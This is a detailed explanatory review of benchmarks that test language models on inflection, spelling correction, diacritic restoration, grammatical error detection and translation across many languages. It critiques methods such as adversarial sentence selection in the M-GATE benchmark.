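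GPT-5.4 was worst at spotting impossible forms, recognizing 12.5% of them. In a sample of 100 of its errors on words without clitics, 41 were impossible forms it had invented. A person who asks for a letter in Arabic will seldom request a form that doesn't exist. Leaving out the impossible forms raises GPT-5.4's score to about 58% with vowel marks and 75% without.

Rarity also made a clear difference. Reda and colleagues looked up each correct form in a large frequency list and compared GPT-5.4's results.

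| Occurrences of the form | Items | With vowel marks | Without vowel marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 721 | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25,699 | 73.8% | 86.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 55,908 | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| None | 397,179 | 52.3% | 71.1% |

Clitics lowered GPT-5.4's score by 19 percentage points, from 67.8% on words without clitics that have a full set of forms to 48.8% on words with clitics. When vowel marks are ignored, the drop was 15 points, from 81.9% to 66.6%. The gap looks smaller when all words without clitics are counted, because they include many nouns that lack a masculine or feminine, where the impossible forms lower the score. The set with clitics excludes those nouns. On all words without clitics, GPT-5.4 scored 57.4%, or 67.9% if vowel marks are ignored.

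In a sample of 100 errors on words with clitics, only four involved the form or order of the clitics. Another 39 involved wrong stems or endings, and 39 involved only the vowel marks. Attaching a clitic such as "and" or "it" apparently makes the rest of the word harder to get right.

### Tests with invented words

A model cannot have memorized the plural of a made-up word. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and asked them to complete "Now there are two ...". Children who answered "wugs" must have used a rule, or at least an analogy with words they knew.

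Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, gave a version of this test to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the five forms that native speakers gave most often, though Turkish rules allow only one answer. The researchers also trained several small programs for the task. The table gives ChatGPT's best result from six kinds of prompt, the best program's result, and how often one speaker's answer matched those of the others.

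| Language and task | ChatGPT | Best program | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English past tense | 82.8% | 100% | 87.6% |
| German plural | 88.9% | 94.3% | 88% |
| Tamil past tense | 43.4% | 63.3% | 43.9% |
| Turkish accusative | 59.0% | 68.0% | – |

ChatGPT matched German speakers, although German has several competing plural endings, while the English past tense is usually just "-ed". It also came close to the Tamil speakers, but there were only five and they often disagreed. The Turkish figure comes from ten words. On three harder Turkish tasks, such as turning one verb form into another, ChatGPT averaged at most 33%.

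Many of its errors were correct forms of the wrong word. It gave "blushed" as the past tense of "blus" and "fried" for "fride". Weissweiler and colleagues call this real-word bias and found it strongest in English and German, the languages with the most training text. A low score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to correct apparent typos, which is often helpful in ordinary use.

Newer models do better on simple plurals. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested six models and 40 native speakers per language in four languages, asking for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each. They took each language's complexity score from a database of grammatical features. Languages that mark more distinctions and attach more endings score higher.

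| Language | Speakers of the language | Complexity | Accuracy of the people tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% |

BERT, a much older model, failed almost completely. The other five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not differ significantly from people overall, but did better than people in English. They were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its complexity did, and inferred that the amount of training text matters more than the grammar.

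Four languages provide little evidence for this. Ranking them by size gives the same order as ranking them by simplicity, except that Greek and Catalan swap places, and the models' scores in those two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.07). Spanish and Catalan provide better evidence, because they are almost equally complex but the models did significantly worse in Catalan. However, some of the Catalan errors were in spelling. For example, models wrote the plural of the invented noun *fronja* as *fronjes* instead of *fronges*, failing to change the *j* to *g*.

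The researchers also acknowledge that the number of speakers is a crude substitute for the amount of text. Basque has about 800,000 speakers and Swahili about 150 million, yet Wikipedia has six times as many articles in Basque as in Swahili. Their complexity score also covers much more than plurals. The general conclusion is still plausible, because Jumelet and colleagues found that accuracy on verb agreement was higher in languages with more text on the web.

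The good Greek results don't contradict the low scores on MORFES. The plural of a regular noun is among the easiest forms in Greek, while most MORFES items are verbs. The models tested were also different.

### Telling a rule from a memory

Testing a model on rare words, unattested forms or invented words reduces the chance that it is repeating something it has read. Rare words have the advantage of being real Greek, with answers that a linguist can settle. But a word's rarity may matter less than it seems. On Arabic words without clitics, GPT-5.4 scored 59.2% for common words and 55.1% for the rarest. The frequency of the grammatical combination, such as a particular person, tense and mood, mattered more. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 65.2% on the most common combinations and 45.2% on those that never occurred in a large sample of Arabic text.

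Small programs trained for inflection behave similarly. In *Morphological Inflection* (2023), Kodner, Payne and colleagues trained four of them on a few hundred forms in each of six languages. In the test designed to separate the two cases, the programs got about 80% right when they had seen the combination of features with some other word, but only 31% when the combination was new. Whether the word itself was new had made much less difference in an earlier SIGMORPHON contest, but *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) concluded that using the same words in training and testing had hidden how difficult inflection is. A stricter version of MORFES would therefore select rare combinations of features as well as rare words.

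YallaMorph tests unattested forms, which a model is less likely to have memorized whole. Reda and colleagues interpret GPT-5.4's lower score on these forms as a sign that it relies strongly on memorization. But GPT-5.4 still got 71.1% of them right when vowel marks are ignored, which would be hard to do without some command of the rules. Neither result is conclusive, because a form missing from the frequency list could still be in GPT-5.4's training data, and unattested forms may be harder for other reasons, such as having more clitics.

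Invented words are the best protection against models recalling memorized answers, but they can still resemble real words. Pantelidou and colleagues invented words by changing the first consonant of existing ones, so the Greek σύννεφο ("cloud") became λύννεφο. A model could recall the real plural, σύννεφα, and replace one letter. People may do something similar, but equal accuracy does not prove that models and people use the same method. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared small models with 107 Spanish speakers on invented verbs. As the title indicates, the models could learn an irregular pattern in real verbs without extending it to new ones as people do.

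Sophea-Genesis provides another kind of evidence, because its developers taught it inflection without using any of the 500 words that MORFES tests. Its production score rose to 84.0%, from 63.0% for the original Qwen model. Some of that gain could come from learning how to lay out an answer. But its recognition score also rose, from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the model writes nothing in the recognition test, so the training probably taught it something about Greek inflection that carries over to other words.

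## Tests of spelling and written correction

A model that knows which ending a word needs can still misspell it. The inflection tests catch some of these mistakes, since MORFES requires the exact accent and YallaMorph scores answers both with and without vowel marks. But most tests of spelling come from research on tools that correct people's writing, not from general comparisons of models.

Research on correction also covers few languages well. *LMSpell* (Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that used pretrained language models to correct spelling. Of these, 47% are about Chinese and 18% about English.

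### Spelling correction in nine languages

Gunathilake and colleagues trained eight models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to correct misspelled sentences in nine languages. They used about 5,000 training sentences per language. They measured precision, the share of a model's changes that were right, and recall, the share of the errors that it corrected, and combined the two into one score:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

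This formula gives precision more weight, on the reasoning that a wrong correction does more harm than a missed error. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for the two largest models and for JamSpell, a conventional spelling checker.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | JamSpell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 95.1 | 96.4 | 18.3 |
| Hindi | 93.3 | 88.3 | 10.0 |
| French | 87.2 | 86.7 | 47.0 |
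| Vietnamese | 78.4 | 67.4 | 5.2 |
| Turkish | 75.5 | 68.1 | 32.6 |
| Indonesian | 75.1 | 67.9 | 37.7 |
| Sinhala | 62.3 | 61.2 | 36.9 |
| Azerbaijani | 50.7 | 59.7 | 20.2 |
| Bulgarian | 48.7 | 50.3 | 42.0 |

The models beat JamSpell in every language, but the scores do not show that they know Korean spelling better than Bulgarian, because each language's test set was made differently. A program inserted the errors into the Bulgarian sentences, and some of these errors change the meaning rather than the spelling. The Hindi set contains mostly grammatical errors.

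The scores also come from models given special training, which most users' models have not had. In Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, Gemma 2 scored 4.1 before this training and 82.9 after training on about 510,000 sentences. Llama 3.1 rose from 38.6 to 75.9. A version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters reached 78.6 with the same data. Very small models can learn to correct spelling, as the Goldfish models learned verb agreement.

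What a model learns may not carry over to other kinds of text. The fully trained Gemma 2 scored 58.3 on Sinhala newspapers, 33.6 on government documents and 31.7 on social media.

### Tashlhiyt and the choice of a standard

Tashlhiyt is a Berber language with several million speakers in southern Morocco and no single standard that everyone follows. Tifinagh, an alphabet of ancient Berber origin, has been the official script since 2003, but people also write the language in Arabic letters and in Latin letters mixed with numerals. In *DATASHI*, Monir and Baou (2026) found the phrase for "at that moment", *ɣakud ann* in their standard spelling, written as *ghakudan*, *ghakudane*, *gha kudan* and *rakudan*.

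For the test, 34 native speakers translated 5,000 English sentences and spelled the results however they liked. Seven experts then rewrote 1,500 of the translations in a standard Latin spelling. Five leading models from late 2025 did the same, with a prompt that listed the permitted letters and the main rules. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the experts' version.

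| Model | Word error rate, no examples | Word error rate, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Large | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.4% | 56.8% |

Even the best model got roughly one word in three wrong, though most of its wrong words were probably close to correct. When given examples, Gemini wrote sentences that differed from the experts' by an average of 3.65 characters, little more than one character per wrong word. Scoring by whole words also penalizes spacing errors heavily. A model that writes *ussanad* for *ussan ad* ("these days") has one wrong word and one missing word.

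Some of the errors are not strictly spelling errors. To turn *our ssn7* ("I don't know") into *ur ssinɣ*, a model must replace a regional ending and use the form the verb takes after a negative word. Monir and Baou also do not report the error rate of the original sentences, so it is unclear how much the models improved them.

The paper attributes most of the errors to doubled consonants, which distinguish words in Tashlhiyt. The counts for this category are hard to interpret, because Mistral's output has 4,056 deletions involving doubled consonants but the experts' text contains only about 3,900 doubled consonants. The category may include other errors in the same words. The models also often replaced emphatic consonants, which the standard marks with a dot, as in *ṭ*. They tended to leave out the small raised *w* that marks lip rounding. It occurs 150 times in the experts' text, and Gemini,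 which did best overall, omitted it 95 times. The paper contradicts itself on whether letters outside the permitted list, such as *č*, counted as errors.

Giving the models the rules made the test fairer, since they did not have to guess which standard the experts had chosen. But the test measures how well a model follows that standard, so a model could write Tashlhiyt that speakers read easily and still score badly.

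### Correcting learners' texts in twelve languages

MultiGEC-2025 was an open competition to correct whole texts, mostly written by foreign learners, in twelve European languages. The task covered spelling, grammar, punctuation and word choice. Masciolini, Caines and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of correction in *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL*. A minimal correction makes the text grammatical with as few changes as possible, while a fluent correction may also rephrase it. One English learner wrote "how many weeks are you in the bed?" The minimal correction only removes "the", while the fluent one reads "how many weeks have you been in bed?"

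For minimal corrections, a program compares a system's changes with those a person made in a reference text. In an invented example from Masciolini and colleagues, the reference has four changes to the learner's text. The system makes two of them, so its recall is 2/4. It also changes "You got relief" to "You got some relief", which doesn't match the reference, so its precision is 2/3. The F0.5 score is 0.625 (the paper gives 0.16 because of an arithmetic error).

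"Some relief" is good English, but it counts as an error because the reference does not include it. Without that word, the score would be 0.83. The penalty is defensible here because the original phrase was already grammatical and the task was to change as little as possible. But learners' sentences can often be corrected in several equally small ways, and a reference usually contains only one. The Czech, Estonian, Russian and Ukrainian texts each have more than one reference, which reduces the problem.

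Fluent corrections vary too much for this method, so the organizers used the Scribendi score, which needs no reference. It uses a language model, Gemma 2 9B, to measure how predictable the text is before and after correction. The system earns 1 point if the new text is more predictable and still similar to the original, 0 if it is unchanged, and −1 if it is less predictable or too different. The final score is the average over all texts.

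A system can get a perfect Scribendi score without correcting most of the errors. When the organizers also applied this score to the minimal corrections in Latvian, the winning system and a much weaker one both scored 1.00, although their F0.5 scores were 80.3 and 44.7.

One team won with a version of Gemma 2 that it had trained on the competition's data. The organizers entered Llama 3.1 8B, which they gave instructions and a single example but no extra training. These are the two models' F0.5 scores for minimal corrections.

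| Language | Trained Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 80.3 | 44.7 |
| Ukrainian | 69.2 | 22.7 |
| German | 67.8 | 52.7 |
| Italian | 66.9 | 42.6 |
| Czech | 61.9 | 38.6 |
| English | 59.6 | 41.6 |
| Swedish | 52.6 | 41.5 |
| Russian | 52.2 | 34.7 |
| Estonian | 51.8 | 27.8 |
| Greek | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| Slovene | 46.7 | 29.5 |
| Icelandic | 21.1 | 8.2 |

*Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) describes the competition's scores in languages with less training text as relatively low. That description fits Llama's scores better than those of the winner, which did best in Latvian and Ukrainian. Scores are hard to compare across languages because the texts range from schoolchildren's writing to master's theses. In Icelandic, the winner made only 6.5% of the reference changes. The Icelandic references are all fluent corrections, so many of the changes the winner missed may have been stylistic.

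Only four teams took part, and the rules did not allow them to give the texts to commercial models, so Claude, GPT and Gemini were not tested.

They also do not show how well any system spells. The organizers removed the labels for each error's type because every source had used a different scheme. Restoring the labels automatically requires a program that can recognize what kind of error each change corrects, and according to *METC* (2026), most of the twelve collections of learners' texts still have no such published program.

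### Restoring accents and tone marks

Testing diacritics is simpler. A program removes the marks from a correct text, the model tries to put them back, and the original serves as the answer key. Three searches of arXiv for work since January 2025 and two web searches found such tests for Arabic, Romanian, Tagalog and Yorùbá. These few searches probably missed others.

In Yorùbá, a Nigerian language with more than 50 million speakers, the letters *igba* written without marks can stand for four words: *igbá* "calabash", *ìgbà* "time", *ìgbá* "garden egg" (a kind of aubergine) and *igba* "two hundred". *Yo-ByT5* (Gali and Muhammad, 2026) tested how well the general model gpt-oss-120b could add the missing marks to 3,330 sentences. The model got 28.4% of the marked letters wrong, while the paper's own model, about 400 times smaller but trained for this task, got 10.1% wrong. The large model also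 often altered the text beneath the marks, preserving it in 53.4% of the shortest sentences but only 3.0% of the longest.

Gali and Muhammad tried only one general model, with one prompt. In *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?*, Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki compared 12 general models with four specialized tools, and many of the general models did better than the tools in both Arabic and Yorùbá. Small models were more likely to add text that was not in the input.

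A high score for restoring diacritics can be misleading when most letters need none. Nadăs and Diosan (2025) calculated in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* that copying the text without adding any diacritics would score 0.81 out of 1 on their combined measure. GPT-4o scored 0.96, but five other models, including Llama 3 8B at 0.77, scored lower than copying would. All the models they tested are now old.

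Romanian also has a recent spelling reform. Since 1993 the standard has required *â* instead of *î* in the middle of most words, so "bread" is now *pâine*, while older books have *pîine*. Nadăs and Diosan tested only the new spelling. A model's training data presumably contains both spellings, but the model would lose marks for restoring the older one.

In Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, accent marks are optional and writers rarely use them. *Puno*, for example, can stand for *punò* ("tree") or *punô* ("full"). De Leon, Fermin and colleagues (2026), in *TDR*, tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 40 such words in news articles. The models restored the marks correctly in fewer than 1% of sentences without special training and in about 97% with it.

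The low scores are weak evidence of poor Tagalog, because a model trained on ordinary text has seldom seen the marks. In a multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options was always the unmarked spelling that newspapers use. De Leon and colleagues asked two professors of linguistics when to write *kilalá* and when to write *kilála*, which both mean roughly "known", and got conflicting advice. They then made their own rule, so an answer that matched one professor's advice could be marked wrong.

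### Tokens and letters

Before a language model processes text, a program usually divides it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model a number for each. The model therefore has to learn indirectly which letters a token contains.

*Do Diacritics Matter?* reports that models coped well with the few vowel marks found in ordinary Arabic text. Adding all the marks split the words into many more tokens and lowered the models' benchmark scores, although the marks make the text less ambiguous for human readers.

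Tokens only partly explain spelling errors. Gali and Muhammad's Yorùbá model, which reads individual bytes, the units computers use to store characters, got 10.1% of the marked letters wrong, compared with 10.3% for a model that reads tokens. Another byte-reading model with the same design but different training got 40.9% wrong. Reading bytes may help a model copy accurately, since changes to the words themselves made up 0.8% of the errors by Gali and Muhammad's model, compared with 26.4% of those by the token-reading model.

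### Spelling in a model's own writing

A model that corrects spelling well may still make mistakes in its own writing, or the reverse. LMSpell, DATASHI, MultiGEC-2025 and the restoration tests begin with an existing text, so they do not measure the mistakes a model makes when it writes for itself. Gunathilake and colleagues warn that models trained on misspelled text could reproduce the errors and pass them on to readers, but they did not test this. Lothritz and Cabot came closer by having a language model grade Luxembourgish headlines, although the grade covered grammar and spelling together.

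Running a spelling checker over a model's replies would be an easy alternative that needs no reference answers. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) used the checker LanguageTool in a similar way, to score the corrections of 17 models. The researchers had to leave out Czech because LanguageTool does not support it. Gunathilake and colleagues had the same problem with Sinhala, for which the checker Aspell has no official dictionary. The method is therefore hardest to use in the languages where models are most likely to misspell. A checker that only looks words up in a dictionary would also accept the Greek νομός ("prefecture") where the writer meant νόμος ("law"), because both are real words.

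## Detecting grammatical errors in 30 languages

A tester can ask a model whether a sentence contains a mistake even in a language with no good spelling checker, as long as someone who knows the language has written the sentences. *M-GATE*, which Tomáš Burkert, Angelika Peljak-Łapińska and David Zelený published in August 2026, tests models this way in 30 languages, from English and Chinese to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. It also has a translation test. All three work for RWS, which sells translation and other language services.

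The 30 languages were chosen because each has a settled written standard and an authority that maintains it, so linguists could agree on what counts as an error. Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts, was left out. Tashlhiyt would presumably not have met the condition either.

### Writing sentences that mislead models

Three professional linguists per language each wrote about 50 sentences, half correct and half faulty. The sentences had to depend on rules that English does not have. One faulty Czech sentence is *Musíme se vyvarovat těmto zbytečným chybám v budoucnu* ("We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future"). The verb *vyvarovat se* ("avoid") needs the genitive, so the sentence should have *těchto zbytečných chyb*. The writer used the dative, which would be right after *vyhnout se*, another verb meaning "avoid".

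The linguists entered each sentence into an app that asked five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1) whether it contained an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two models answered wrongly, and three did for the Czech sentence. The same rule applied to correct sentences, which qualified if at least two models reported an error in them. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* gives an English example that sounds wrong but is grammatical: "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would."

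The other two linguists for the language then checked each sentence, and either could reject it. They saw its label and the writer's explanation of the error, but not which models it had misled. About 83% of the sentences passed. This check was needed because RWS paid only for sentences that misled enough models, which gave the writers a reason to submit doubtful ones. However, each reviewer could see the other's verdict, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

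This left roughly 110 to 140 valid sentences per language. The researchers kept 50 correct and 50 faulty ones, preferring those that misled the most models. It seems some sentences were included against the rules, since the researchers report keeping 9% of the candidates that misled no model and 33% of those that misled only one. They keep the final sentences private to prevent contamination and publish only unused ones, such as the Czech example.

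### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The model is given one sentence at a time and asked in English, as a yes-or-no question, whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. It does not have to find the error, so it would get full credit for the Czech sentence even if it answered yes because of a word that was correct. A wrong answer also does not prove that the model has not learned the rule, because Hu and Levy found that a model's answers to such prompts can be less accurate than judgments based on the probabilities it assigns.

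The researchers score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the results for faulty and correct sentences in one number from −1 to 1. Let *TP* be the number of faulty sentences that the model flags and *FN* the number it accepts. Let *TN* be the number of correct sentences that it accepts and *FP* the number it flags. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

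Suppose a model judges 34 of the 50 faulty sentences and 34 of the 50 correct ones rightly. *TP* and *TN* are then 34, *FP* and *FN* are 16, and

MCC = (34 × 34 − 16 × 16) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 900 / 2,500 = 0.36.

An MCC of 0.36 therefore corresponds to about 68% correct answers, and an MCC of 0 to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always answers "no" also gets 50% right, but calculating its MCC would require dividing by zero, so the researchers set the score to 0.

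### Results for 53 models

The researchers tested 53 models from 13 developers, many of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 82 configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 shared the highest average over the 30 languages, 0.36, and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed with 0.30. Qwen3-235B came last with −0.34. Even using each model's best configuration, the median was −0.02, and 29 of the 53 models scored 0 or less.

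The public leaderboard has grown since the researchers recorded these scores in July. tcworld counted 70 models in its report on the launch. The ranking it gives, which predates Claude Fable 5.2, still has Gemini 3.1 Pro first in grammar and GPT-5.5 first in translation.

On average, the models flagged 44% of the faulty sentences and accepted 54% of the correct ones, so they missed errors somewhat more often than they raised false alarms. The researchers suggest that many of the errors are common in the models' training text because native speakers make them too. The faulty sentences were also harder from the start, which partly explains the lower score on them. Of the 1,500 faulty sentences, 1,308 had misled at least two of the four panel models other than GPT-4o, compared with 990 of the 1,500 correct ones.

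In most languages, the linguists found it harder to write correct sentences that models rejected than faulty ones that models accepted. This is better evidence that models are biased towards accepting sentences. The two best models did not show this bias in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the faulty sentences, but also 42% of the correct ones.

Reasoning raised most models' grammar scores and sharply lowered a few. The table compares each model's score without reasoning to its score at a high or automatic reasoning setting. The Mistral scores with reasoning are calculated from the published drops in score.

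| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

The researchers checked Grok's drop and found that it came from more wrong answers, not from answers that their program had misread. All three models that did worse at detecting grammatical errors with reasoning translated better with it, so reasoning had not damaged their command of the languages in general.

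The gains from reasoning may be somewhat exaggerated because at least three of the five models used to select the sentences answer without reasoning. The test therefore contains many sentences that such models get wrong. Reasoning is also expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $240 to run on the grammar test and scored 0.17, while Gemini 3.5 Flash with minimal reasoning scored 0.19 for about 23 cents.

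### Why most scores are near zero

The headline of TrainAI's press release for the benchmark, *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), is accurate for some languages but easy to misunderstand. A model that knew nothing about a language would score about the same as a coin flip. A model scores much worse only if its judgments are consistently wrong, which can happen when test designers select sentences that models get wrong.

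If a model misjudged 100 of 10,000 sentences, and linguists built a test from only those 100, half of them grammatical and half ungrammatical, the model would score −1 despite having judged 99% of the original sentences correctly. M-GATE is less extreme because the researchers used five models to select sentences and then tested many others, but different models make many of the same mistakes. According to tcworld, Meta's Muse Spark scored 23% on the Fijian sentences. Guessing would almost never do that badly on 100 sentences, so the score reflects the selection more than simple ignorance of Fijian.

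Other test makers also select questions this way. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its developers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, which the University of Sydney (2026) gives as the reason for the test's unusual early results. This method keeps a test difficult enough to separate strong models, but the score does not estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary questions.

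The scores in M-GATE fall steeply as the number of panel models that a sentence misled rises.

| Panel models misled | Median model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.35 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The researchers also tested five configurations on 541 sentences outside the benchmark that the linguists had written and checked. For each sentence, at most one of the five panel models had given a wrong answer.

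| Model | MCC on the benchmark | MCC on the unused sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −0.16 | 0.68 |

If mistakes are evenly divided between faulty and correct sentences, a score of 0.94 means about 97% right and 0.68 means about 84%. These models therefore do much better than guessing on easier errors. The researchers call this a sample of typical errors without adversarial selection, which is not quite accurate. They left out every sentence that had misled two or more models, which made the sample easier, so the second column probably overstates the models' ability. Performance on a random sample of the errors people make very likely lies between the two columns, and probably much closer to the second.

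GPT-4o's results on another test also suggest that the choice of sentences lowered its score in M-GATE. It ranks near the bottom there, and linguists chose the sentences partly because they misled GPT-4o. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *MELA* that it did well on 46,000 acceptability judgments that were not chosen to mislead it.

A model that scores well on a balanced test may still proofread unreliably, because most sentences in real texts are correct. Suppose a document has 1,000 sentences, 20 of them faulty, and a model judges 97% of each kind correctly. It will flag about 19 of the faulty sentences and 29 of the correct ones, so about three in five of its warnings will be false.

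RWS has a commercial interest in the headline finding that general models are unreliable in many languages. The finding supports the case for RWS's own AI translation product, Language Weaver Pro, and for Burkert's advice in RWS's *AI's language gap is closing* that companies continuously validate models with high-quality, culturally nuanced data. However, the researchers themselves published the results on easier sentences, which considerably weaken the headline finding. Outsiders cannot check the labels on the scored sentences, though, because these are private.

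### Whether the selection favoured some developers

If models from the same developer share weaknesses, using Llama 4 Maverick to choose the sentences would put Meta's other models at a disadvantage too. To test this, the researchers kept only the 2,196 sentences that had misled at least two of the four panel models from other developers, and scored every model again. They compared the change in the scores of Meta's models with the change for all other models, and repeated the test for each of the other four developers.

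| Developer | Model on the panel | Gain relative to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 |

The selection therefore understates the performance of Meta's, DeepSeek's and xAI's models by enough that their ranks could change, but it had little effect on Google's and OpenAI's. The xAI model on the panel, Grok 4.1 Fast, is not among the 53 models tested, so the xAI result must come from a weakness it shares with later versions of Grok.

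Anthropic had no model on the panel, which may have helped Claude Fable 5 slightly in its tie with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When choosing between equally hard sentences, the researchers also kept those that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 got wrong, so Gemini's true lead could be a little larger than its measured lead. The re-scoring doesn't show how good the models are in absolute terms, because every remaining sentence had been misjudged by at least two models.

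### Comparing scores between languages

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.60 in Brazilian Portuguese and −0.04 in Japanese. Nearly all the models scored at or below chance in Japanese and Polish, while most did better than chance in Nepali and Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda makes up about 0.003% of the pages in Common Crawl and Japanese 5.7%, so it would be very surprising if models were actually better at Kinyarwanda grammar than at Japanese grammar.

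The scores cannot support that conclusion because each language has its own 100 sentences about its own rules, and there is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of a Czech case ending with that of a Japanese rule. The difficulty of each set also depends on how good the three linguists were at misleading models and how many hard sentences they had left to choose from after the checks.

The faulty Kinyarwanda sentences are also shorter than the correct ones, with a median length of 24 characters compared with 54. Someone who knew no Kinyarwanda could get 90 of the 100 right by calling every short sentence faulty. The researchers tested nine models in the four languages where length was the best clue, and found no sign that the models used it. A model receives one sentence at a time without the correct answer, so it has no opportunity to learn the pattern.

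Comparing models or successive releases within one language is legitimate. In Nepali, for example, newer models tend to score higher. But small differences mean little, because with 100 sentences, a score of 0.36 has a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for a model's average over all 30 languages. The published scores also come from a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable. At the models' normal settings, the best and worst of three runs in the same language typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy.

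### Translation and the amount of web text

The translation test does allow comparisons between languages, because it uses the same 100 English sentences for all of them. A model translates each sentence into one of 29 languages and then back into English, so a poor result can be traced to a single language, unlike in the four-language sequences of Lost in Translation. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade how much of the original meaning remains, and the researchers convert the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. On the 50 hardest sentences, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.82 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.40.

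To check the models' grading, three professional linguists graded 300 of the results. Like the models, they saw only the English sentences. Their average grades had a correlation of 0.78 with the models' grades.

The average score for a language depends strongly on its share of Common Crawl.

| Language | Share of web pages | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
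| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the share is 0.86, so the share accounts for about 74% of the variation in scores. The logarithm treats every tenfold increase in web text as an equal step. Related languages could have inflated the correlation, but it was 0.89 after averaging the languages within each family. Maltese is the clearest exception. The researchers point to its status as an official language of the European Union, which has produced high-quality translations that a count of web pages misses.

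Newer models are catching up in languages with little text. Over the period covered by the models tested, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten least-resourced languages, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine best-resourced languages other than English, partly because those scores had less room to rise.

Across models, the correlation between grammar and translation scores is 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.71. The GPT-5 models are among the best at translation but do poorly on grammar, while Mistral's models are weak at translation but rank in the upper half for grammar. The researchers conclude that the two tests measure related but distinct abilities.

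That is plausible, but the lowest grammar rankings are weak evidence for it. Mistral Large 3 scored exactly 0.00 in nine of the ten best-resourced languages and −0.10 in English. A model scores exactly 0.00 if it gives the same answer to all 100 sentences, and −0.10 if it gives the same answer to 99 and is wrong about the other. Mistral Large 3 was therefore probably not distinguishing faulty sentences from correct ones. It still ranks above GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which scored −0.16 on these sentences but 0.68 on the easier ones, where giving the same answer throughout would also earn 0. The correlation between grammar and translation could well be higher on sentences that were not chosen for misleading models.

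### The missing human baseline

No people took the grammar test, and the researchers leave a human baseline to future work. The share of sentences that passed review, 83%, cannot serve as one because the reviewers saw the label and the explanation before they decided.

Native speakers would probably make mistakes on this test too. RWS had told the linguists to look for errors that native speakers commonly make, so some Czechs would presumably accept the dative after *vyvarovat se*. A model that accepts it may have learned Czech as many people write it, while the test follows the official standard. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether 0.36 is far below an educated speaker's result or close to it.

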